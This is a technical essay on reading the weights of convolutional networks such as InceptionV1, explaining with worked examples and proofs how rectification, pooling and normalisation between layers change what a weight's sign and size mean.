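# Reading the weights of convolutional networks when rectification, pooling and normalisation lie between the layers

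## Convolutional networks and the claim that their weights can be read

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the final layer mostly gives the right label. The trained network may have millions of weights, none of them chosen by hand.

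Researchers have usually studied convolutional networks through their outputs, or through the images that make particular parts respond. Since 2020 a group of researchers has tried to read the weights directly, one at a time, as an engineer reads a wiring diagram. They take a positive weight from one detector to another to mean that the first excites the second, and a negative weight to mean that the first inhibits the second. But between one weighted sum and the next, the network also clips the signals, pools them and often rescales them, and each of these operations changes the effect that a weight of a given sign and size can have.

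### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, for instance seven pixels wide, seven high and three colours deep. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. It repeats this with the same weights across the image, and the results form a new grid called a channel. A layer has many filters, each producing one channel, and the next layer treats the stack of channels as the first layer treated red, green and blue. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the output of a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel.

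A unit, which much of the literature calls a "neuron", is a channel considered as a detector, either at one position or over all positions. A feature is a property of the image that the unit responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle.

The weights between two layers form an array with four indices, which Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, list as relative x position, relative y position, input channel and output channel. Written out, the weighted sum for output channel $j$ at position $(x, y)$ is

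$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} W[u,v,i,j]\; a_i(x+u,\,y+v)$$

where $a_i$ is the value of input channel $i$, $b_j$ is the bias, and $u$ and $v$ run over the width and height of the filter. The sum $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation. Fixing $i$ and $j$ leaves a small grid of weights, and that grid is what people normally mean by "the weight" from one unit to another in a convolutional network. It can hold positive numbers in one corner and negative ones in another.

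Three operations may come between this sum and the next one. Rectification, or ReLU, replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves the others unchanged; the result is the unit's activation. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of a channel in each small window, which usually shrinks the grid. Normalisation rescales the signals and takes two forms. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel using statistics that stay fixed once training ends. Local response normalisation divides a channel's activation by a measure of how active nearby channels are at the same position, so its effect varies from image to image.

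### The order of operations in InceptionV1

Most of the work on reading weights concerns a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and it won the classification task of that year's ImageNet competition, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recounts. It has 22 layers with weights. The first three are ordinary convolutions. After them come nine "Inception modules", each of which splits its input into four parallel branches and then stacks the branches' output channels together:

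- a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels at a single position;
- a 1×1 convolution that cuts down the number of channels, followed by a 3×3 convolution;
- the same arrangement with a 5×5 convolution;
- a 3×3 max pooling followed by a 1×1 convolution.

Bottlenecks are 1×1 convolutions that reduce the number of channels to save computation. In the module called mixed3b, a bottleneck reduces 256 input channels to 32 before the 5×5 filters. Rectification follows every convolution in the network, including the bottlenecks.

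The table of layers in Szegedy and colleagues' paper omits the normalisation layers. A definition file for the network, hosted by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), includes two local response normalisation layers before the first Inception module. One comes before its neighbouring pooling layer and the other comes after. The table below combines the layer order from that file with the sizes from the paper.

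| Stage | Operations, in order | Grid and channels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, rectification | 112×112, 64 |
| | max pooling, local response normalisation | 56×56, 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution, rectification | 56×56, 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution, rectification | 56×56, 192 |
| | local response normalisation, max pooling | 28×28, 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | two Inception modules | 28×28, 256 then 480 |
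| | max pooling | 14×14, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | five Inception modules | 14×14, 512 rising to 832 |
| | max pooling | 7×7, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | two Inception modules | 7×7, 832 then 1,024 |
| | average pooling, final weighted sum | 1,000 class scores |

The obstacles to reading a weight depend on where it lies in the network. Only rectification separates conv2d1 from conv2d2, but a weight from conv2d2 into mixed3a acts on a signal that the network has rectified, divided by the activity of neighbouring channels and then pooled.

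It also matters which copy of the network is loaded, because versions with the same name can have different architectures. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* defines a GoogLeNet without local response normalisation. It instead puts batch normalisation between each convolution and its rectification, and it uses 3×3 filters where the original has 5×5 ones, which is a known bug according to a comment in the code.

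### From pictures of weights to pictures of features

The first layer's weights are easy to read. Its input channels are red, green and blue, so each of the 64 filters in conv2d0 is a 7×7 block of colour values that one can print as a tiny picture, with grey for zero. A filter that responds to a vertical edge shows a light stripe next to a dark one. Papers on vision networks have printed such pictures for years.

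This stops working one layer later. A filter in conv2d2 is three pixels wide, three high and 64 channels deep, so it cannot be printed directly as a colour image, which has only three channels. A factorisation can reduce the 64 channels to three, which can then be printed in colour. Voss and colleagues recommend this as a quick check that the filters have some spatial structure, but add that the picture reveals little about what the weights do in the larger network. More fundamentally, a reader cannot interpret a weight of 0.4 on input channel 17 without knowing what channel 17 responds to. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, and the units to registers whose contents the engineer must work out and name before the instructions make sense.

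Feature visualisation is the usual way to find names for the units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, compute how changing each pixel would make a chosen unit respond more strongly, change the image slightly in that direction and repeat. The target can be a channel at one position or the whole channel. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. The method therefore has to favour natural-looking images. One option is to penalise fine-grained variation. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

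Optimising an image gives causal evidence that a search through real photographs does not. Photographs that excite a unit may share features that have no influence on it, whereas an optimised image contains what the optimisation put there to raise the unit's value. But an optimised image can mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. For unit 143 of mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element turned out to be fur texture. The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, so no single name fits it. If two units are wrongly named, the weight between them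 will be misread, however carefully it is measured.

A picture of weights is also easy to confuse with a picture of activations or attributions, so the difference is worth fixing with numbers. A weight belongs to the network and stays the same for every image. An activation is the value of one unit on one image. An attribution is the share of a unit's value on one image that one assigns to an earlier unit, and within a single weighted sum the obvious choice is the weight times the incoming activation. Take a weight of −2 from a unit whose activation is 0.5: the attribution is −1. On an image that leaves the source unit at zero, the weight is still −2 and the attribution is 0. (Across several layers there is no single obvious way to divide up the credit, and methods differ.)

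### The claim of the Circuits work

In March 2020 a team at OpenAI opened a series of articles on InceptionV1 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which set out the case for reading weights. The team made three claims, which it labelled speculative. The first is that networks are made of understandable features, each a unit or a combination of units in a layer. The second is that weights join these features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

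The claim about circuits in "Zoom In" concerns the meaning of a weight. The paper defines a circuit as a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weighted connections between them in the original network. Every unit is a weighted sum of earlier units followed by rectification, so anyone who understands the features at both ends of a connection should be able to understand the connection too. "Zoom In" reports that this worked better than expected, and that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". Its leading example is a curve detector built from detectors of smaller curves. The paper also gives a rule for signs: where the weight at some position is positive, an earlier unit that fires there excites the later one, and where it is negative, the earlier unit inhibits it.

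Olah and colleagues offer a way to test such a reading, which is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They concede that many small weights remain unexplained, and that if a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another unit with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They also say that the weights in their diagrams are often the product of a bottleneck's weights and those of the larger filter behind it, which leaves out the rectification in between. They mention this in passing as a technicality, but whether it is only a technicality depends on what "excites" means.

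### What "excites" can mean

At minimum, a positive weight from unit A to unit B could show a local causal effect, meaning that raising A slightly while holding every other input fixed raises B's pre-activation. When a number enters the weighted sum directly, no experiment is needed to establish this, because on every image the pre-activation changes by the weight times the change in that number. This guarantee applies only to B's pre-activation, which rectification may then set to zero, and to the number that enters the sum, which may no longer be A's activation after pooling and normalisation.

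The sign of the weight from A to B also does not show whether B tends to be active when A is across natural images. Suppose B's pre-activation is A − 2C, where C is a third unit that is always exactly as active as A on real photographs. B's pre-activation then equals −A, so it falls whenever A rises, even though the weight from A is positive and raising A alone would still raise it. Association between units with no weight connecting them is also common. Olah and colleagues note that detectors of fur texture and dog bodies could be highly correlated while being importantly different features. Two such units might have no connection at all.

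The strongest reading of a weight is that the network has this connection because exciting B with A helps it do its task. Most talk of "algorithms" in the weights assumes something like this. Testing it requires removing the weight and seeing whether performance suffers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the connections from each word fragment to the model's prediction of the next one. For the fragment "IN", it reports that the largest weight on the direct path favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight excites its target but has no useful function, and the study attributes it to the model having squeezed too many connections into too little space. This example comes from text and from weights obtained by multiplying matrices together,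 so it doesn't show how common such weights are in an image classifier, but it does show that a weight's function can't be inferred from its size and sign alone.

### A small worked example

A weight's sign can fail to match its effect even in an example small enough to work out by hand. A target unit receives input from two channels, A and B, over a two-by-two window. Its weights are +1 for A and −0.5 for B at every position, and its bias is −1. On the Circuits reading, A excites the target and B inhibits it. We first assume that there is no operation between the layers, so the target receives the pre-activations of A and B directly.

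| Position | A | B | A's contribution (× 1) | B's contribution (× −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| top right | −1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| bottom right | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| total | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The target's pre-activation is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. B does not lower it overall, even though all four of B's weights are negative. B's values at the top left and bottom right are also negative, so they raise the target by 1 and 1.5 respectively. At the top right, A has a positive weight but lowers the target because A is negative there.

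Adding 1 to B at any position still lowers the target by 0.5. But it no longer follows that B "inhibits" the target in the ordinary sense, in which B's response to an image lowers the target. That inference requires inputs that cannot be negative, which rectification ensures in InceptionV1.

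## Rectification: inputs that are never negative

In the worked example, B's negative weights raised the target wherever B was itself negative. Rectification rules this out. It turns the pre-activation $z_i$ of a source unit into the activation $a_i = \max(0, z_i)$, and the next layer applies its weights to that. Each term of the next weighted sum is then

$$W[u,v,i,j]\;a_i(x+u,\,y+v), \qquad a_i \ge 0.$$

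Multiplying a weight by a non-negative number can enlarge it, shrink it or reduce it to zero, but it can't change its sign. So every term has the sign of its weight or equals zero. With this sign rule, any pre-activation splits into three parts,

$$z_j = b_j + E_j - I_j,$$

where $E_j$ adds up the terms with positive weights and $I_j$ is the combined size of the terms with negative weights. Neither is below zero on any image.

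The rule also means that zero is both the lowest value a unit can take and its value when it does not respond. An active unit with a negative weight therefore always inhibits the target, making its sum lower than if that unit were silent. The description of weights in *Visualizing Weights* as exciting or inhibiting depends on this. Negative weights have this effect in every convolution in InceptionV1 after the first and in the final weighted sum, because max pooling and average pooling of non-negative numbers give non-negative numbers, and local response normalisation divides them by a positive number.

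Suppose the target in the example is now a 1×1 filter, which computes a separate sum at each position with the same weights (+1 for A, −0.5 for B) and the same bias of −1.

| Position | A, B before rectification | A, B after | Target's sum without rectification | Target's sum with rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 3, −2 | 3, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| top right | −1, 4 | 0, 4 | −4 | −3 |
| bottom left | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
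| bottom right | 2, −3 | 2, 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

With rectification, B no longer raises the target at the top left and bottom right. At the top right, A no longer lowers the target through a positive weight, so the sum rises from −4 to −3. B's total contribution to the original target, which summed over the whole window, changes from 0 to −2.5.

The word "excitation" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from the general case, in which the sign of a term is the sign of the weight times the input. It calls a term a positive excitation if its sign matches that of the whole sum without the bias. At the top right of the example, that sum is −2, all of it from B, so B's contribution is a positive excitation by the paper's definition but inhibition by the one used here.

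### Inputs that take both signs

The first layer of InceptionV1, conv2d0, is an exception because its inputs can be negative. Szegedy and colleagues subtract the mean from the red, green and blue values before the first convolution, so a pixel darker than average enters as a negative number. If the mean is 120 and the pixel's value is 40, the network receives −80, and a weight of −0.5 contributes +40. A negative weight in conv2d0 is therefore better read as a preference for dark pixels at that spot than as inhibition. A filter with a light stripe beside a dark one responds most strongly to an image with the same arrangement, where both stripes contribute positively.

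Networks that use another function instead of rectification can have the same problem at every layer. The table compares some common choices. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, here 0.1, instead of replacing them with zero as ReLU does. The sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

| Function | Output at −2 | Output at −1 | Output at 1 | Can the output be negative? | Can it fall as the input rises? |
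|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 | no | no |
| leaky ReLU | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1 | yes | no |
| tanh | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0.76 | yes | no |
| GELU | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0.84 | yes | yes |

The sign rule fails completely with tanh. If the inputs are balanced around zero, the outputs are as likely to be large and negative as large and positive, so the sign of a weight alone does not indicate the sign of its contribution. The choice of function also seems to affect how trained networks use positive and negative weights. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce report in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models* that a division of labour between the two disappears with non-rectified activations.

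*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$. GELU is a milder case in one respect, because its output never goes much below −0.17, so a term whose sign disagrees with its weight is always small relative to that weight. But GELU is also non-monotonic, which makes it harder to interpret a unit's incoming weights, since a positive weight can raise the unit's pre-activation and still lower its output. For example, if the weight raises the pre-activation from −2 to −1, the output falls from −0.05 to −0.16.

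### Thresholds and silent inhibition

A rectified unit is active exactly when $E_j - I_j > -b_j$. If the bias is negative, $-b_j$ is a threshold that the net excitation has to exceed. The target in the example has a bias of −1, so it is active only where A − 0.5B is greater than 1. If the bias is positive, the unit is active when it has no input and stays active until inhibition outweighs the sum of excitation and bias.

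A negative pre-activation, which is easily confused with a negative weight, can occur without any inhibition. With A at 0.5 and B at 0, the target's sum is −0.5 because the excitation falls short of the threshold; the negative weight contributes nothing. The next layer can't tell how large the shortfall was, because rectification turns both −0.5 and −200 into zero.

This limits what inhibition can do to a unit's output. Write $s = b_j + E_j$ for the sum as it would be without inhibition. Adding inhibition of size $I$ lowers the activation by

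$$\max(0, s) - \max(0, s - I) = \min\big(I,\ \max(0, s)\big).$$

When A = 3 in the example, $s = 2$. If B is 2, the inhibition is 1 and the activation falls by 1. If B is 6, the inhibition is 3, but the activation falls by only 2 because it can't go below zero. At the top right of the window, $s$ is −1 before B's contribution of −2, so the target's output is zero with or without B's weight there.

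The weight still matters at that position because it changes how much excitation the target needs to become active. With B at 4, A must exceed 3, whereas without B it would only have to exceed 1. Excitation can also leave the output unchanged, since raising A from 0 to 2 at that position increases the target's sum but keeps its output at zero. So a weight has its full effect on the unit's activation when the unit is active, and none when its sum is well below zero.

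At least one closely studied unit in InceptionV1 usually has a negative pre-activation. Unit 379 of mixed3b, usually written 3b:379, detects curves of one orientation. Across the ImageNet photographs, its mean pre-activation is about −200, and it is active in about 11% of cases. Among those cases, frequency falls roughly exponentially as the activation rises, so weak responses far outnumber strong ones.

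The values below zero contain a good deal of information about what inhibits the unit. The photographs with the highest pre-activations contain curves that match the unit's preferred one, and those with slightly positive values contain curves that are too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Photographs with values near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs. The lowest values come mainly from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Some researchers have studied this inhibition by searching for images that drive a unit as low as possible, but rectification removes the information before it reaches the layers after mixed3b.

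Rectification can hide the effect of deleting an inhibitory weight. If the experimenter records only the activation of 3b:379, the deletion will show no effect on any image where the sum stays below zero, however much the weight was contributing. Recording the pre-activation avoids this problem, but later layers may never receive what it measures.

Sums may often be negative because the network has learned to keep each unit inactive for many specific reasons, and the pattern of low values in curve detectors gives this explanation some support. Training may also produce negative sums without any such reasons. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Bug or Feature²* that training pushes weights in a negative direction simply because the activations they multiply are not negative.

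The argument concerns the start of training, when the weights are random and average zero. For a network trained on squared error, the slope of the error with respect to the pre-activation of an active unit $i$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \Big(\sum_k \mathbf{v}_k a_k - \mathbf{y}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the combined effect of the later layers on the outputs per unit of $a_i$, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the correct outputs. Since $\mathbf{v}_i$ is random, its product with $\mathbf{y}$ averages zero. Its product with itself is positive, and the products with the other $\mathbf{v}_k$ are not negative on average. So the slope is positive on average: an active unit in an untrained network mostly adds noise to the output, and turning it down reduces the error. The slope for a weight into that unit is the same quantity multiplied by the incoming activation. After rectification that activation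 is zero or positive, so the training algorithm tends to lower the weight.

Shvetsov and colleagues proved this for the start of training and then tested it experimentally. They trained a five-layer network on random inputs with random targets, so there was nothing to learn, and the weights still drifted negative in every layer but the first. The argument predicts this exception because the first layer's inputs had not passed through an activation function. In trained rectified networks, the share of negative pre-activations was about 71% for a plain fully connected network, 80% for a small vision transformer and 89% for a small language model. It was only 44% for a convolutional network with batch normalisation, which recentres the sums.

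These experiments did not include InceptionV1, but the original version does not subtract a mean between its layers, so I see nothing obvious that would prevent the drift there.

 

A general surplus of negative weights, then, is weak evidence that each of them has a job.

### Inhibiting an inhibitor

The sign rule covers one weight between adjacent layers. A unit can excite another through two negative weights in a row. Suppose a third unit, C, lies one layer before B and inhibits it, so that B = max(0, 4 − C), and A is held at 3. The target's sum is then 3 − 0.5B − 1.

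| C | B | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |

Raising C from 0 to 4 raises the target from 0 to 2, although both weights on the path are negative. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition. Unlike direct excitation, it has a ceiling, because C can only remove inhibition that B was supplying. Once B is silent, raising C further has no effect, and on an image where B is silent for some other reason, C has no effect at all. Multiplying the two weights gives (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5, which is C's effect on the target only while B is active.

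Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, study networks in which every weight is zero or negative. When the inputs to a layer rise, its outputs fall or stay the same. A second layer reverses this effect, so in a network with an even number of layers, raising an input can never lower the final output. Someone inspecting the weights one layer at a time would see only inhibition, even though the network's overall effect is purely excitatory.

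### What a network cannot compute without negative weights

The reverse restriction, with every weight zero or positive, is much more limiting. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, proved that such a network is monotone, meaning that raising any input never lowers any output. Of the activation function, the proof assumes only that it never decreases.

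The proof goes layer by layer. Take two inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ with every component of $\mathbf{x}$ at most equal to the matching component of $\mathbf{y}$, written $\mathbf{x} \preceq \mathbf{y}$. The difference between the two weighted sums of unit $j$ is

$$\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i + b_j\Big) - \Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big) = \sum_i w_{ji}\,(y_i - x_i) \ \ge\ 0,$$

because every factor on the right is non-negative. The activation function never decreases, so it keeps the two values in the same order. The outputs of the layer therefore satisfy the same relation as its inputs, and the argument repeats for the next layer. The bias cancels out, which means that no choice of thresholds can make up for the missing negative weights.

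A simple function that breaks this condition is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues compare three points. A monotone function $F$ must satisfy

$$F(0,0) \le F(1,0) \le F(1,1),$$

while XOR has the values 0, 1 and 0. Suppose that $F$ came within some error $\varepsilon < 0.5$ of XOR at all three. Then $F(1,0)$ would be above 0.5 and $F(1,1)$ below it, contradicting the second inequality. So every such network is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere, no matter how many layers or units it has. (The first inequality does the same for the opposite function, with values 1, 0 and 1.)

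Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to convolutional networks. A convolution is a weighted sum that reuses its weights at different positions, so the proof applies to it unchanged. Max pooling also preserves order, because if the largest value in a window of $\mathbf{x}$ is at position $p$, then $x_p \le y_p$, and $y_p$ is at most the largest value in the same window of $\mathbf{y}$. Skip connections, which add an earlier output to a later one, preserve order too. Local response normalisation, which they do not cover, does not preserve order, because a rise in one channel increases the number by which its neighbours are divided. In InceptionV1 the theorem therefore covers the layers from mixed3a to the class scores. If all the weights in those layers were non-negative, no rise in the inputs to mixed3a could lower any of the 1,000 scores.

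One negative weight is enough to repair the failure on XOR. Wang and colleagues show this with three hidden units, by flipping the sign of one unit's outgoing weight. The following network, for inputs of 0 or 1, has that form:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The third unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the contributions of the other two units. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. If the weight were +2, the output for two active inputs would be 4.

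The theorem limits each output separately, so it doesn't limit a classifier that compares outputs. For example, a network can score the answer "different" as $x_1 + x_2$ and the answer "same" as $0.5 + 2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The scores are then 0 and 0.5 for (0,0), 1 and 0.5 for one active input, and 2 and 2.5 for (1,1). Picking the higher score solves XOR without negative weights, because comparing the scores is equivalent to subtracting one from the other. Wang and colleagues state that their results for two classes extend easily to more, but this holds only if each class has its own fixed cut-off, not if the network picks the class with the highest score, as InceptionV1 does.

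The theorem applies more clearly to individual detectors inside the network. The target in the worked example has an activation of 2 when A is 3 and B is 0, but its activation falls to 0 when B rises to 4. No monotone network can compute that from A and B. A unit meant to respond to one thing unless another is present needs a negative weight somewhere between the inputs and the unit.

### Levelling off

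A rectified network with non-negative weights can't compute every function that never decreases. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives a short proof. Rectification is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are also convex, as is the largest of several convex functions. The network is therefore convex, with or without max pooling, so its output can rise more and more steeply as its input grows, but it can't rise and then level off.

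Their example is the square root on the interval from 0 to 1. If a convex function $N$ is within $c$ of the square root everywhere on this interval, then $N(1/4)$ is at least $\tfrac12 - c$. By convexity, $N(1/4)$ is also at most $\tfrac34 N(0) + \tfrac14 N(1)$, which is at most $\tfrac14 + c$. Hence $c$ is at least 1/8.

Negative weights remove the limit. Consider

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b) = \min(1,\ a + b) \qquad \text{for } a, b \ge 0.$$

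Both inputs inhibit a unit with a positive bias, and that unit inhibits the output. The output rises with $a$ and $b$ until it reaches 1, then stays there. For inputs of 0 or 1, this is the logical "or". Sartor and colleagues proved more generally that rectified networks with four layers and only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, which rectified networks with only non-negative weights cannot do.

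There is some evidence that training produces this arrangement. *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (2014) examines a rectified network trained to remove noise from image patches. Its most invariant units, those whose response changes least when a pattern's details change, tended to have only negative weights. The paper interprets positive weights as building coincidence detectors, which act like a logical "and", and negative weights as then pooling those detectors, like an "or". If so, reading those negative weights as "this feature counts against that one" would get their role backwards.

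Negative weights can also greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks whose units output only 0 or 1. These networks avoid the convexity problem and can approximate any monotone function with four layers, even without negative weights. They used a result about logic circuits without negation to construct a monotone function that an unrestricted network can approximate with a number of units polynomial in the number of inputs, but that requires exponentially many units when negative weights are not allowed.

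None of these proofs shows what a particular weight is for. Even XOR has more than one solution. The network $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ also computes it, with two negative weights on the inputs, none on the outputs, and no unit that detects that both inputs are active. Wang and colleagues describe their theorem as a first step that addresses whether negative connections exist, and leave their arrangement to later work. A network may also contain unnecessary negative weights. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) gives a small example in which a negative weight feeds a unit that outputs the larger of 1 and the weighted input. The weighted input never exceeds 1, so the unit always outputs 1 and the network stays monotone despite the negative weight.

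## Max pooling: present somewhere in the window

In the worked example, each weight multiplied an activation at a known position. If a max pooling layer comes first, a weight in the next layer multiplies

$$m_i = \max_{p \in P} a_i(p),$$

where $P$ is the set of positions in the window and $a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. This is the channel's strongest response in the window. The next layer can't tell which position produced it, or whether other positions came close. The sign rule still holds, but a positive weight now means "excited if the feature is anywhere in this window", and a negative one means "inhibited if the feature is anywhere in this window".

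Suppose a 2×2 max pooling layer sits between the example's rectified channels and the target. In one window, A has the values 3, 0, 0 and 2 after rectification, and B has 0, 4, 1 and 0. Pooling reduces them to 3 and 4, so the target's sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Without pooling, the sum at the top left was 2, because B is 0 there. B's response of 4 comes from the top right, where A is 0, but after pooling it still counts against A's response from the top left. With pooling, the target therefore responds to A somewhere in a window that has little B anywhere, rather than to A without B at the same position.

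Positive weights become less specific too. If B's weight were +0.5, the sums at the four positions would be 2, 1, −0.5 and 1, but the sum after pooling would be 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The target would respond strongly to a combination of A and B that occurs at no single position.

Pooling discards position only within a window. A 3×3 filter in the next layer covers nine windows, so it can still distinguish a feature on the left from one on the right. The pooling layers between the stages of InceptionV1 use 3×3 windows that move two positions at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap. Positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart in the image, so a response can move by up to 16 pixels and stay inside one of the windows that feed mixed4a.

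In each Inception module, one branch pools before its 1×1 convolution, so two 1×1 weights on the same source channel can mean different things. A positive weight in the plain 1×1 branch means that the feature is at this position, while one in the pooling branch means that it is there or next to it.

### Average pooling measures amount

Average pooling would give 1.25 for both channels because their responses have the same total, even though B's strongest response is larger than A's. The target's sum would then be 1.25 − 0.625 − 1 = −0.375. A channel with a single response of 4 has the same average as one with four responses of 1, whereas max pooling gives 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A positive weight after average pooling therefore means that the target is excited in proportion to how much of the feature the window contains.

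InceptionV1 averages over its final 7×7 grid, so a weight of 0.49 from a channel to a class score is equivalent to a weight of 0.01 at each of the 49 positions.

### Exchanging pooling with other operations

Pooling the pre-activations and then rectifying the result gives the same answer as rectifying first. Let $f$ be any function that never decreases, and let $z_{q}$ be the largest pre-activation in the window. Every other $z_p$ is at most $z_q$, so $f(z_p) \le f(z_q)$. The largest output is therefore the one at $q$:

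$$\max_p f(z_p) = f\big(\max_p z_p\big).$$

Rectification never decreases, and neither does adding a bias or multiplying by a positive constant. The exchange fails for GELU, which can decrease.

The equation also implies that a pooled channel is zero only when its pre-activation is zero or below at every position in the window. Suppose another unit inhibits B strongly enough at the top right to reduce the 4 there to zero. B still has a response of 1 at the bottom left, so its pooled value is 1 and the target's sum rises from 0 to 1.5. Without that remaining response, the sum would have risen to 2.

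Multiplying by a negative constant reverses the order of the values, so it can't trade places with max pooling. For any $c > 0$,

$$\max_p(-c\,z_p) = -c\,\min_p z_p.$$

With B's activations and $c = 1$, negating before pooling gives $\max(0, -4, -1, 0) = 0$, while pooling before negating gives −4. A network that rescales a channel by a negative factor before pooling, as batch normalisation can, therefore passes on the channel's weakest response instead of its strongest.

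Armenta and Jodoin (2020) reach the same result algebraically in *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks*. They also show that positive rescaling doesn't change the function a network computes, even with max pooling between the layers. For example, one can double the weights and bias that feed a rectified unit and halve the weights that leave it. The size of a weight after pooling therefore means little unless one also knows the typical size of the response it multiplies.

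### Only the winner passes a gradient

A small change to the maximum value in a window changes the pooled value by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect, so the gradient is 1 at the position of the maximum and 0 elsewhere. *Symbolic Tensor Neural Networks for Digital Media* (2018) describes recording this position in the forward pass, then adding the output's gradient there in the backward pass. If windows overlap, a position can hold the maximum in several of them and receives a gradient from each.

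The weight after pooling is the same for every image, but it connects the target to whichever position in the window has A's strongest activation. In the example, that position is the top left, but on another image it could be the bottom right.

The gradient can mispredict the effect of larger changes. Raising B at the bottom left from 1 to 3 has no effect, but raising it to 6 increases the pooled value by 2 and lowers the target's sum by 1. Ablation can also disagree with attribution. The winning activation for A has an attribution of 3, but setting it to zero lowers the target's sum by only 1, because the response of 2 at the bottom right becomes the new maximum. Ablating the two responses separately lowers the sum by 1 for the winner and 0 for the other, although removing both lowers it by 3.

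### Linear substitutes for the maximum

Tracing a connection back through a pooling layer requires a coefficient for each position in the window. Ying and colleagues treat max pooling on a given image as a weighted sum, with a coefficient of 1 for the position with the largest value and 0 for the others. These coefficients reproduce the pooled value exactly, but only for that image.

Expanded weights, which multiply out the weights of several layers, need coefficients that don't depend on an image. *Visualizing Weights* recommends ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. ProGamerGov (2020) proposed options for Captum, a PyTorch interpretability library, to replace max pooling with average pooling and rectification with a layer that returns its input unchanged.

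A third method uses the image but avoids an abrupt switch between winners. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), a paper on maps of how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer, describes a rule that shares the gradient among all positions in proportion to their activations. This makes the maps smoother. The table applies the rule's coefficients to the example.

| Method | Coefficients for A (3, 0, 0, 2) | Coefficients for B (0, 4, 1, 0) | Target's sum | Same for every image? |
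|---|---|---|---|---|
| recorded winners | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | no |
| proportional shares | 0.6, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0 | −0.1 | no |
| average pooling | 0.25 at each position | 0.25 at each position | −0.375 | yes |

None of these methods can reverse the sign of the next layer's weight, since every coefficient is zero or positive. They differ in where they place the connection and how strong they make it. Average pooling is partly justified as a summary over many images, because if each position holds the maximum equally often, the recorded-winner coefficients average to exactly the average-pooling coefficient. But it understates the connection's strength when a feature appears at only one position. In a 3×3 window, it passes on a ninth of what max pooling would.

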